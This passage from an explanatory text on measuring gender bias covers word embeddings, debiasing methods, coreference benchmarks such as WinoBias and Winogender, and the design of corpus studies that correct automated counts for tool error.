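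The best models had already reached nearly equal coreference scores on Winogender, with the two largest versions of FLAN-T5 at 97.4 and 97.5. Both scored lower on WinoPron, but their scores were again nearly equal, at 89.0 and 88.8. The male shares for the GPT models show that pronoun preferences still vary between models, but the ranking depends on which set of sentences a researcher uses.

The test sentences may also have been in the models' training data. WinoBias and Winogender have been public since 2018, and companies train language models on web text. Both sets contain each sentence with male and female pronouns in equal numbers, so a model that had memorised them might show a smaller gender preference on the tests than in ordinary use. Gautam and colleagues did not release WinoPron as plain text, to keep it out of training data, but they still advise caution with models trained on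 data from after August 2024. For a recent model, a small gap on any of these tests is weak evidence of low bias unless newly written sentences give the same result.

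## Debiasing embeddings and its effect on coreference

A neural coreference system might link "he" to sheriffs because the vector for "sheriff" is close to the vectors for male words. Or it might have learned the preference from its own training text, and the association in the vectors might make no difference. A correlation between the vectors and the system's choices cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher can test them by changing the vectors, retraining the system and testing it on the same sentences. If the preference weakens by more than the randomness of training would explain, the vectors contributed to it.

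Debiasing means changing an embedding, its training data or a system so that a measured gender association shrinks. Most researchers who have done it wanted to reduce bias rather than trace its causes.

### Neutralising and equalising vectors

The best-known method is hard debiasing, by Bolukbasi and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction from pairs such as she–he.
2. Neutralise the words that should have no gender. This means subtracting the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction and rescaling the rest to length 1.
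3. Equalise pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. Both words get the same non-gender part, the average of the two, and gender parts of equal size and opposite sign that bring each vector to length 1.

In this invented example, the first number is a word's position along the gender direction, with positive values for female.

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
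| "Nurse" | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Grandmother" | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.63, 0.78) |
| "Grandfather" | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.63, 0.78) |
| Cosine of "nurse" and "grandmother" | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Cosine of "nurse" and "grandfather" | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Neutralising alone makes "nurse" closer to "grandfather", because the vectors for the two grandparents differ in more than gender. Equalising removes the other differences, so "nurse" is equally close to both. But this loses a useful distinction, because only "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting someone from a new rule.

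Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to choose 218 gender-specific words, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. The method neutralises all the others by setting their gender component to zero. Afterwards, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%, and scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point. The drop in stereotyped analogies is weak evidence of debiasing, because of the problems with analogies described earlier and because the method removes the gender component of neutral words by design. A better test would use a measure that the method does not directly control.

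### Words that still cluster together

In the two-number example, "engineer" at (−0.60, 0.80) would end up at the same point as "nurse", (0, 1). Real vectors have 299 other dimensions, which hard debiasing leaves almost unchanged for neutral words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 and each has a gender component of 0.30, far above the average of 0.08 for occupations. After neutralising, their cosine is (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 0.56. Neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but they are still close to each other.

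Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information survives debiasing. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

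Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. It predicted whether a word had leaned male or female before debiasing with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% for the original embeddings and 50% for guessing. For occupations, the number of originally male-leaning words among a word's nearest neighbours still correlated with its original gender score at 0.606, down from 0.747 before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

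The experiments show that gender can be recovered from the debiased vectors, but they show less clearly how much of the remaining gender information is stereotype. The most gendered words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so the clusters partly separate topics. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep football words close to one another. If most football coverage in a corpus is about men, an embedding that keeps those words close will also let a classifier recover gender.

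Removing more directions does not solve the problem. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) applied principal component analysis to the differences between gender pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings, then removed the components one after another. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing the first brought the average projection on the gender direction close to zero, which the method almost guarantees. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Words also moved further from their original positions with each removal and lost more of their original neighbours.

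Kresin and colleagues infer that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. But their procedure has no equalising step, so "he" and "she" can still differ in those dimensions. After full hard debiasing, which includes that step, a WEAT that uses only equalised pairs must give zero for neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg therefore used first names as the gendered words, and all three original gender associations were still significant.

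### The WinoBias gap, step by step

These tests examine only the embedding. Zhao and colleagues put hard-debiased vectors into the neural coreference system and reran WinoBias. They also changed the system's training text, OntoNotes, by replacing names with codes and adding a second copy with the genders swapped. The table shows the gap in F1 between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

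| Names in training text | Vectors | Swapped copy added | Gap, knowledge | Gap, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Original | No | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Replaced | Original | No | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Replaced | Debiased | No | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Replaced | Original | Yes | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Replaced | Debiased | Yes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

On the knowledge sentences, the gap falls from 26.6 to 21.3 with coded names, to 7.9 with debiased vectors as well, and to 1.1 with the swapped copy added. (The F1 scores given for the second row, 73.5 and 51.2, actually differ by 22.3, but this hardly matters here.)

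Replacing names and adding the gender-swapped copy both change how words are used in the text from which the system learns coreference. Debiasing the vectors changes only how words are represented. The original GloVe vectors were trained on other text, so swapping genders in OntoNotes doesn't change them.

Debiasing the word vectors cuts the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points, which is the most direct evidence in this literature that gender associations in word vectors affect a system's answers. The size of the drop does not show how much of the bias comes from the vectors, because it depends on the order of the changes. Debiasing the vectors removes 13.4 points if done first but 4.8 if done after swapping the text. Swapping the text removes 15.4 points if done first and 6.8 if done second. The effects probably overlap because the biased answers depend on both a gender signal in the vector for "sheriff"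 and a learned tendency to match that signal to the pronoun, so weakening either one closes most of the gap.

Closing the gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences did not make the system much better at WinoBias overall. On knowledge sentences, its F1 rose from 49.4 to 62.8 for anti-stereotypical ones but fell from 76.0 to 63.9 for pro-stereotypical ones. The system had lost the stereotype cue, which was right half the time, and had little to replace it with. On ordinary OntoNotes text, its F1 fell from 67.7 to 66.3, and nearly all of that drop came from replacing names with codes.

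The feature-based system gives similar evidence about usage. It has no word embeddings but uses Bergsma and Lin's table of usage counts. Zhao and colleagues made the table's masculine and feminine counts equal for every noun. With names already replaced, this cut the gap on knowledge sentences from 9.1 to 0.2 points, whereas swapping genders in the training text cut it only to 7.7. For the grammar sentences, the balanced table cut the gap from 13.5 to 3.6 points. Most of this system's gap therefore came from the table.

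### Other systems and other vectors

Later experiments confirm that swapped training text works, but the effect of debiased vectors varies more. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested each change to the text separately in a system built on the language model RoBERTa, with ten training runs for each condition. Before any change, the gap across all WinoBias sentences was 6.63 points. Replacing names did not reduce it (7.26), while swapped text cut it to 2.30. The effect of the first step in the 2018 sequence may therefore be specific to the system used then, or partly chance.

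Orgad and colleagues also measured how easily a small classifier could predict an occupation's stereotypical gender from its vector inside the system. The score was 0.96 before any coreference training, 1.98 after ordinary training and 1.50 after training with swapped text. In RoBERTa, changing the text also changes the representation, so the two can't be varied independently as they can in the older system with its fixed GloVe vectors.

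*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports a gap of 29.6 points on the knowledge sentences for a system that used both GloVe and ELMo vectors. Retraining with gender-swapped text reduced the gap to 1.0 point. A second method, meant to neutralise the vectors without retraining, averaged the vectors from each test sentence with those from a gender-swapped version. It left a gap of at least 11.1 points on the knowledge sentences but only about one point on the grammar sentences.

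Two other studies changed how the static vectors were made. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) trained GloVe to concentrate gender information in one number of each vector, which a user can delete. On WinoBias, the gap was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 with the new vectors and 16.1 with that number deleted. Gonen and Goldberg could still use these vectors to predict which gender a word had been associated with before debiasing, with 96.53% accuracy. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports the smallest gap of the embeddings it compared. Its average F1 also rose from 75.1 to 85.0 on sentences where grammar can settle the answer, so the removed gender cue seems to have been interfering there.

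The same vectors can also behave very differently in two systems. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, cites a result for RAN, a method that pushes apart neutral words that are close mainly because of gender. RAN reduced the WinoBias gap from 30.2 to 0.4 points in the older neural system. In a newer system that also had unaltered ELMo vectors, Dawkins found that it reduced the gap only from 29.0 to 19.6 points. A debiased embedding can therefore be called safe only for a particular system.

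### Stereotypes without gendered words

Dawkins also tested whether the gender information that Gonen and Goldberg found affects coreference. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", no word is gendered by definition, but writers describe women's looks more often than men's, and most nurses are women. If a system links "they" to the nurse in this sentence more reliably than to the doctor when the two nouns are swapped, it is using an association between "nurse" and "beautiful".

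| Static vectors | Swapped text | WinoBias gap (F1) | "They" gap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | No | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | No | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| GloVe | Yes | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Yes | 2.1 | 27.0 |

Hard debiasing closed three-quarters of the WinoBias gap but less than a fifth of the gap for "they", as one would expect from Gonen and Goldberg's results. However, the gap for "they" rose to 22.4 points with a different method, which repeatedly finds and removes the direction from which a linear classifier can best predict gender, until the classifier is right only 52.9% of the time. This rise complicates the explanation. The association may have survived in the ELMo vectors, which Dawkins did not change, or it may not depend on gender being recoverable.

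The jump from 14.3 to 27.0 when swapped text was used with the hard-debiased vectors also has no obvious explanation. All the sentences follow nearly the same template, so a small change in how a system handles that template could change thousands of answers. The experiment is good evidence that a small WinoBias gap can coexist with other gender stereotypes, but it does not reliably rank the methods.

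### Correlations between WEAT scores and applications

Single before-and-after comparisons don't show whether a lower embedding score generally means a less biased system. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of trained models. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased either by removing some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences (at most 5% of the text) before training the embedding, or by moving word pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" together or apart in a finished embedding.

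The study measured bias in each embedding with WEAT and used the embedding in a coreference system or a hate speech detector. For coreference, the outcome was the gap in precision or recall on WinoBias. For hate speech, it was the difference in performance between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. The Spanish version of the hate speech test also covered migrants.

No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in applications held across all the conditions. In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers altered finished vectors and a moderate negative one when they altered the training text. Gender bias in Spanish had no positive correlation in any condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test applications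 directly.

They left out hard debiasing because it barely changes a word's neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications. On WinoBias, however, hard-debiased vectors cut the gap from 21.3 to 7.9 points. Neighbours matter for some purposes, but the gender direction itself can evidently affect results on a pronoun test.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also state that WEAT remains a good descriptive measure of bias in human texts, but their experiments did not test this. A score can describe a corpus accurately even if it fails to predict a system's behaviour, but the shuffled Wikipedia discussed in an earlier section gives separate reasons to doubt that WEAT describes texts accurately.

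### A reply with matched words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had measured different biases. The WEAT lists contain words such as "salary" and "algebra", while WinoBias uses occupations such as "sheriff" and "housekeeper". They therefore ran WEAT on the WinoBias occupations, comparing "he" and "him" with "she" and "her". For hate speech, they took characteristic words from the tweets. They made 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias and calculated rank correlations between the two types of metric.

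| Application measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the old lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias gap | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover precision, recall and F1 for word2vec and fastText, and for both types of WinoBias sentence. For coreference, the reply describes a strong relationship where there is no reliable one.

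Katô and Miyao changed both the words used to alter the embeddings and the words used to measure them, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of either change. In the matched condition, they used the WinoBias words and words close to them for both purposes. With the old lists, they altered the embeddings using words for careers, science and the arts. That may have moved the vectors for "sheriff" and "housekeeper" too little to change the WinoBias gap much, and a correlation needs variation in both measures. Scoring one set of embeddings with both word lists would show how much of the difference comes from the measurement alone.

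The high correlations are best understood as the result of an intervention. When researchers move "sheriff" towards or away from "she", the system's treatment of female sheriffs changes accordingly. This supports a causal link for these words in a system with fixed static vectors. It does not show that WEAT would correctly rank unaltered embeddings, as a developer choosing between them would need it to.

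Evidence from models that have not been debiased is less encouraging. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 contextual models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of fairness do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches and noisy data. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 had been debiased, so the models may have varied too little in bias to reveal a correlation. The objection is statistically fair, but developers have to compare models like these.

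The reply does not show that WEAT is useful for hate speech detection. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so single-word associations are probably a poor guide. In coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 10 points on WinoBias, and Katô and Miyao themselves warn against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the system. The original study's practical advice therefore still holds, although its title is too broad.

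### One classifier, opposite verdicts

The correlations also depend on how researchers measure bias in the application. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, examined a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they took the difference in precision between women and men and correlated it with women's share of the occupation. On the original test data, the correlation was 0.71. When they balanced the test data so that each occupation had as many women as men, the correlation for the same classifier was −0.80 if they repeated biographies and −0.89 if they discarded them.

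An invented example shows how this can happen. A test set of biographies has 90 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 900 women and 900 men in other jobs. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the female nurses and 80% of the male ones, and it wrongly labels 2% of the other women and 1% of the other men as nurses. Its precision is 81/(81 + 18), or 0.82, for women and 8/(8 + 9), or 0.47, for men. If the researcher repeats the male nurses' biographies until there are 90, precision for men becomes 72/(72 + 9), or 0.89. Precision is now higher for men than for women, although the classifier's prediction for each biography is unchanged.

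Recall is safer in this respect because it is calculated only from people who really are nurses. The corresponding correlation for recall was 0.78 on the original data and 0.75 on both balanced versions. Other measures changed in conflicting directions. Sufficiency, which compares how often women and men with the same predicted job really hold it, fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when the data was balanced by repeating biographies, but rose to 9.15 when it was balanced by discarding them. Orgad and Belinkov recommend using balanced test data and either reporting several measures or explaining the choice of one.

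They also found that the choice of text matters when measuring the representation. Sufficiency correlated with how easily gender could be predicted from the classifier's vectors when those vectors came from the same biographies (r² = 0.567), but r² dropped to 0.025 when they came from WinoBias sentences. This result, from a different task and kind of model, supports Katô and Miyao's argument that both measurements need to concern the same thing.

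Low bias in an application can also be temporary. In the same occupation task, Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on data with equal numbers of women and men in each job. The correlation between its recall gaps and women's share of each job fell from 0.76 to 0.32. When they retrained only the final layer, which turns vectors into predictions, the correlation rose to 0.70 because the vectors still contained gender information that the new layer could use.

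### Larger language models

Studies of language models also disagree about whether bias in a model's representations carries over to its behaviour. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) altered a small language model's input embeddings and found that bias in its later behaviour changed too, which again supports a causal link. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured a model's built-in bias and its bias on tasks in the same way, and found that the first can carry over to the second. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about status associations and decisions.

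*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early negative results came mainly from static embeddings and tasks such as coreference, which differ a good deal from the decisions people now ask language models to make. Another possible reason for the conflict is that tests of a model's internals use unusually clear cases. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), detection scored a perfect 1.0 on artificial counterfactual text but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where 0.5 is chance. An association that is easy to detect in a sentence written to reveal it can be faint in the text a model usually handles.

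## Designing a corpus study that can be compared with these results

A researcher with a collection of texts can design a study whose results can be compared with the published findings. The steps below use an invented example in which a researcher studies how a regional newspaper writes about women at work, using the paper's archive of 20 million words.

### The claim and the word lists

The first step is to write the intended claim in one sentence and decide whether it concerns usage, association or behaviour. "A fifth of the engineers in this newspaper are women" concerns usage. Readers will probably care most about this claim, but only a count of people can support it, not an embedding. "'Engineer' is closer to male words than 'nurse' is" concerns association, which the researcher can measure from neighbouring words or from vectors. "A program trained on this archive will often fail to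 link 'she' to an engineer" concerns behaviour, so the researcher needs a program and test sentences to check it.

The next step is to fix the gendered words and the occupations before looking at any results, and to use the same two lists for every measurement. The eight female and eight male words from Caliskan and colleagues are a reasonable choice, since Valentini and colleagues used them for both counts and vectors. The 60 Winogender occupations already have published figures for employment, web news and the answers of three coreference systems, so a new count can be compared with all of them. If each measurement used its own lists, two results might disagree only because the words were different.

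Some of these occupations will be rare in a local paper. Valentini and colleagues left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences, and a similar cut-off is harmless if the researcher sets it in advance. They also point out that counts treat synonyms as unrelated words, so a count-based score may need a longer list of gendered words. If it does, the researcher should use the longer list for the vectors too.

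### Frequency apart from association

A comparable corpus study would report separately how often each gender appears in the archive and which words are associated with it. These can move in opposite directions, and a single gender score could hide either trend. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, studied 104,000 works of fiction and found that the language describing men and women has grown steadily more alike since the middle of the nineteenth century, yet the share of description devoted to women fell until the 1960s.

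The newspaper results can fit in one table, with the total counts of female and male words above it. Each row gives an occupation's number of occurrences, its PMI score and its vector score, with an interval for each score.

### Training, retraining and shuffling

The study should train its embedding on the archive. Downloaded vectors, such as the Google News ones, were trained on other text, so they provide no evidence about the regional paper. They also often lack word counts, which is why Valentini and colleagues had to use each word's frequency rank for the two downloaded sets they examined. To compare the archive with a published result, the study should run the same program with the same settings on the archive and on a public corpus such as Wikipedia.

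A study needs more than one training run, because scores vary from run to run. *Word Embeddings* (2020) measured how stable 1,000 words were over 16 runs of word2vec, GloVe and fastText, then repeated this with 16 new runs. The two sets of stability values correlated at more than 0.92, so 16 runs are enough to tell which words are stable.

The choice of articles also introduces chance variation into the scores. To measure it, *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) draws 20 random samples of texts, each as large as the original corpus, with some texts repeated and others left out. The researcher trains an embedding on each sample and sorts the 20 scores. The second-lowest and second-highest scores mark a 90% interval, and with 40 samples they mark a 95% interval. If positive scores are male and the interval for "engineer" runs from −0.01 to 0.08, it includes zero, so the vectors do not establish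 a male association, even if the average score is positive.

The study also needs a baseline from shuffled copies of the archive, because frequent words still had a male score in shuffled Wikipedia text. If "engineer" scores 0.05 in the real archive and averages 0.04 across five shuffled copies, little of the score comes from how the journalists used the word. Subtracting the baseline may not give the true association, so the study should report both scores.

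All this repetition takes little computing time for a corpus of ordinary size. Valentini and colleagues needed about two hours for each pass of skip-gram through 1.7 billion words on a desktop computer with four cores. At that speed, 16 repeated runs, 20 resampled runs and five shuffled runs on 20 million words, with five passes each, would take about five hours in total.

### Reading the lines

For each occupation in the results, a corpus study can sample perhaps 50 random lines in which the occupation occurs near a female word and 50 in which it occurs near a male one. The researcher then records whether the gendered word refers to the person in that occupation or to someone else. If the female word refers to the engineer in only 15 of the 50 lines, the score mostly reflects the people who appear alongside engineers. Fifty lines give a rough estimate, here 30% with a margin of about 13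 points, but that is enough to rule out many wrong interpretations.

For a vector score, the researcher can look up which neighbours "engineer" shares with the male words and read lines that contain them.

### What one finding allows about another

The table sets out what follows when a researcher has one kind of finding and wants to draw a conclusion about another.

| Step | What may be concluded | What may not | Evidence that would license more |
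|---|---|---|---|
| Usage to representation | If an occupation is common and its contexts are strongly skewed, vectors trained on the same corpus will probably lean the same way. | How strongly they lean, or how vectors trained on other text behave. | Repeated training on the corpus and on a copy in which only the usage in question has changed. |
| Representation to behaviour | A system that uses these vectors has a gender signal available to it. | That the system relies on the signal, or that an embedding with a lower score gives a fairer system. | Retraining the system with altered vectors and nothing else changed, then testing it on the same occupations. |
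| Behaviour to usage | The system treats "she" and "he" differently in these sentences, and its training text is one possible source. | That the training text, or any other text, seldom shows women in the occupation. | Hand-checked counts from the text the system learned from, and a retrained system after that text has changed. |

The second row is strict because WEAT scores and WinoBias gaps were not consistently related across hundreds of trained embeddings. The third row is strict because a system may have learned from several sources, or may follow hand-written rules, as the Stanford system does.

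### When the counting tool has a gender bias

Researchers use coreference systems to count people rather than words, as Urchs and colleagues did for the *taz*. A system that seldom links "she" to "engineer" will find few female engineers, and the result will look like a fact about the newspaper. Citing that count to explain why coreference systems are biased would be circular. All three systems in the Winogender study used Bergsma and Lin's table, so a count of managers made with one of them would also partly reflect the news of some twenty years ago.

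Suppose an archive contains 300 mentions of women and 700 of men, and the tool finds 60% of the mentions of women (180) and 80% of the mentions of men (560). Women then make up 24% of the mentions it finds (180 of 740), but 30% of those in the archive.

The researcher can correct the counts by labelling a sample by hand and measuring the tool's recall for each gender. Dividing each count by the recall for that gender gives 180/0.6 = 300 and 560/0.8 = 700, which restores the 30% share (300 of 1,000).

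That works only if the tool's errors are all misses. If it also labels 30 of the missed women as men, it counts 590 men. Dividing by 0.8 now gives 737.5, and women's share comes out at 28.9%. The correction therefore needs precision as well:

true count = tool's count × precision / recall

The precision for men is 560/590, so the corrected count is 590 × (560/590) / 0.8, which is 700 again.

Some tools instead give each passage a yes or no, for example on whether it describes a woman. For these, *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the formula

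true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a tool flags 22% of passages, catches 70% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true share of real cases is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. This assumes the tool makes errors at the same rates in the archive as in the labelled sample.

### Errors in real tools

In *The Gender Gap Tracker*, Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues (2021) counted the people whom seven Canadian news outlets mentioned and quoted, and compared their system with human annotators. Underwood and colleagues report precision and recall for BookNLP, a program that identifies characters in English fiction. In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau (2025) report the same measures for their own program on French fiction. The table converts these results into how many women and men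 each tool counts for every 100 in the text. The last column gives the share of women each tool would report if the true share were 30%.

| Source | What the tool counts | Women per 100 | Men per 100 | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwood and colleagues | Characters, English fiction | 88 | 94 | 28.6% |
| Bourgois and Poibeau | Mentions, French fiction | 103 | 96 | 31.6% |
| Torabi Asr and colleagues | People quoted, Canadian news | 77 | 88 | 27.2% |
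| Torabi Asr and colleagues | People mentioned, Canadian news | 117 | 120 | 29.4% |

Errors can also raise the count of women, as in the French program, which overcounts them slightly because it attributes some mentions of men to female characters. Recall alone is a poor guide to how accurate the measured share of women will be. The Canadian system in the last row found 77.6% of the women mentioned and 92.1% of the men, yet its share of women was nearly right because false positives made up the difference.

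These distortions are modest, much smaller than the one in the invented case. They matter most when the finding is also small, such as a rise of two points over a decade. If the errors stay constant, they leave a trend mostly unchanged. Underwood and colleagues rely on this when they note that BookNLP's accuracy seems relatively stable over time.

A correction can also fail because of how researchers report precision and recall. Torabi Asr and colleagues give a recall of 64.6% for women quoted, but their counts and precision imply about 72%, perhaps because they averaged the rates over articles. Correcting the system's counts with the published rates would give 29.7% women among the people quoted, whereas the annotators found 27.5%. A study that corrects a total should calculate precision and recall from all the labelled mentions together.

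A study that leaves out coreference can still miscount men and women. *GraphLit* (2026), a study of character networks, avoids coreference on full books as too noisy and slow, and infers gender from characters' titles, a list of about 8,000 names, and pronouns within three words. When Bourgois and Poibeau tried similar rules on French fiction, the rules were seldom wrong but found only 37% of the mentions of men and 47% of the mentions of women. At those rates, if women made up 30% of mentions, an uncorrected count would put their share at about 35%.

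Correcting a corpus study's counts for detection errors cannot recover everyone a coreference system misses. In tests by Cao and Daumé, coreference systems detected at least 95% of "he" and "she" pronouns, about 90% of "they" and about 13% of newer pronouns such as "xe". Two of the systems never detected a newer pronoun, and dividing by the detection rate cannot correct a count of zero.

### Labelling a sample by hand

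Published benchmark scores cannot replace a hand-labelled sample. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (2024) argues that results on OntoNotes do not predict performance on fiction. In OntoNotes, a chain of linked mentions has about four members on average, compared with 83 in the novel *Manon Lescaut*. *BOOKCOREF* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) confirms that current systems do worse on whole books than on shorter documents. But a low coreference score need not mean a bad gender count, because confusing two men does not change the number of male mentions. The French program's coreference F1 was about 74 when it started from correctly marked mentions, while its F1 for gender was above 91 for both men and women.

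The sample used to check a tool's accuracy has to come from the texts, because a sample of the tool's output cannot reveal the people or characters it missed. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) relied on BookNLP and checked the gender of ten characters the program had found. Even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. Torabi Asr and colleagues ran a much larger check on the most quoted people in each month, covering more than 195,000 quotes, and found an error rate of 0.1%. This is excellent evidence that the system rarely gives a prominent name the wrong gender, but the check could not detect women whose quotes the system never picked up.

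They chose the articles for their main evaluation partly by the system's own results, taking those in which it had found less than 30% women among the people quoted. Articles in which it had overcounted women were therefore unlikely to be included. *Design-based* sampling avoids this problem. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) proposes that researchers control each document's probability of being chosen for hand-labelling, then use the labels to correct the tool's results. The correction is valid even if the tool is badly biased. Suppose, in the simplest case, that the tool counts 2,000 women in 1,000 articles, and that annotators find 50 more women than the tool did in a random sample of 100 of them. Each article had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the researcher multiplies 50 by ten and adds the resulting 500 to the tool's count, for an estimated total of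 2,500.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that a small hand-labelled sample gives unbiased but imprecise estimates without any tool. In the earlier case with 30% women, if the researcher measures recall on 30 mentions of women and 70 of men from a very large archive, the corrected share has a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%. The 100 labelled mentions alone would give 22% to 40%, so the tool improves precision only a little. Both intervals are too narrow if many of the mentions come from the same few articles.

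A comparison between groups needs a sample from each group. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, using a program that detects appeals to values, such as security or achievement, in news and party manifestos. If a tool has the same error rates in every group, the differences it measures are smaller than the real ones. In their example, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A tool that finds half of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give 11.3% and 7.7%.

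But correcting every group with the same error rates inflated some differences by up to 3.9 times, because the program's real error rates varied between groups. Corrections based on each group's own labelled documents detected 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. About 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts for the clearest differences. A study of gender may need a different number, but a researcher who compares the newspaper's sports and culture pages should label articles from both.

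Few researchers correct their results for classifier errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used automatic text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one used them to correct its results. The paper also rejects the common belief that such errors can only weaken a finding. With a toxicity classifier that was 92% accurate, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but this relationship was not detectable with human labels.

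### A study of masculinity in fiction

*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen*, a 2026 study of 150 British and American novels, examines which models of manhood dominate passages about men. It uses BookNLP to select the 22,197 passages, out of 35,434, that have more male than female mentions. Of the remainder, 12,831 had more female mentions, and 406 were tied or had too few mentions.

The study then traced the changes with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same passages. A topic of gentlemanly respectability fell from 22.6% of the selected text in the earliest period to 1.5% in the latest, while an adventure topic rose from 4.9% to 24.4%.

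The study checked this selection by measuring the male share of pronouns in the passages it kept, which stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This check can detect one serious failure. If BookNLP had often mistaken women for men in the oldest novels, passages full of "she" would have entered the sample and lowered the share for that period.

It covers only the passages the program kept, so it cannot detect those wrongly discarded. If BookNLP missed many men in the domestic scenes of early novels, the study would lose fathers and suitors from the earliest period, but the pronoun share of the remaining passages could stay the same. First-person narration, which occurs in 43 of the 150 novels, is also a problem. "I" has no gender, so a passage in which a man describes his wife may look like a passage about a woman. Underwood and colleagues left first-person narrators out of their study for this reason.

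The check is also not fully independent of BookNLP, because both use much of the same evidence. According to its documentation, BookNLP infers a character's gender from the pronouns linked to that character and from prior information about names and titles. Selecting passages with more male mentions also pushes the male share of pronouns above half almost automatically.

The main result is still credible despite these problems. Selection error could produce a change of around 20 points only if it were large and differed between periods, and the study found the same directions in British and American novels separately. The study estimated intervals by resampling whole novels, which is the right unit, but resampling does not correct a faulty selection. A stronger check would be to have annotators label, say, 50 passages from each period, drawn from both the kept and the discarded passages.

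### What each kind of study leaves out

Ghosh and Wilson found that 151 of the 189 papers in their review (79.9%) addressed gender, and 37 (19.6%) focused on gender and occupation. Race or ethnicity was the second most common topic, at 30.2%. Some of the papers cite the availability of labelled data as the reason for studying gender, which they use as an example of bias in general.

These percentages describe research on AI systems at four leading venues. The reviewers searched by keyword, screened only the first 250 results for two of the venues, and excluded work that used language models to analyse fairy tales. The percentages therefore do not show what people who study gendered texts work on.

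Corpus studies cover much that occupation tests cannot. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues examined masculine generics, and Baker examined titles such as "Ms". Torabi Asr and colleagues found that men made up 71% of the sources quoted in about 613,000 Canadian news articles. Stuhler (2024) studied who acts and who is acted on in fiction from 1850 to 2010, and found that female characters were consistently more passive, especially in books by men. A WinoBias score would not change if a newspaper quoted men and paraphrased women. A test built on job titles also omits women who appear in the news as victims, wives or neighbours.

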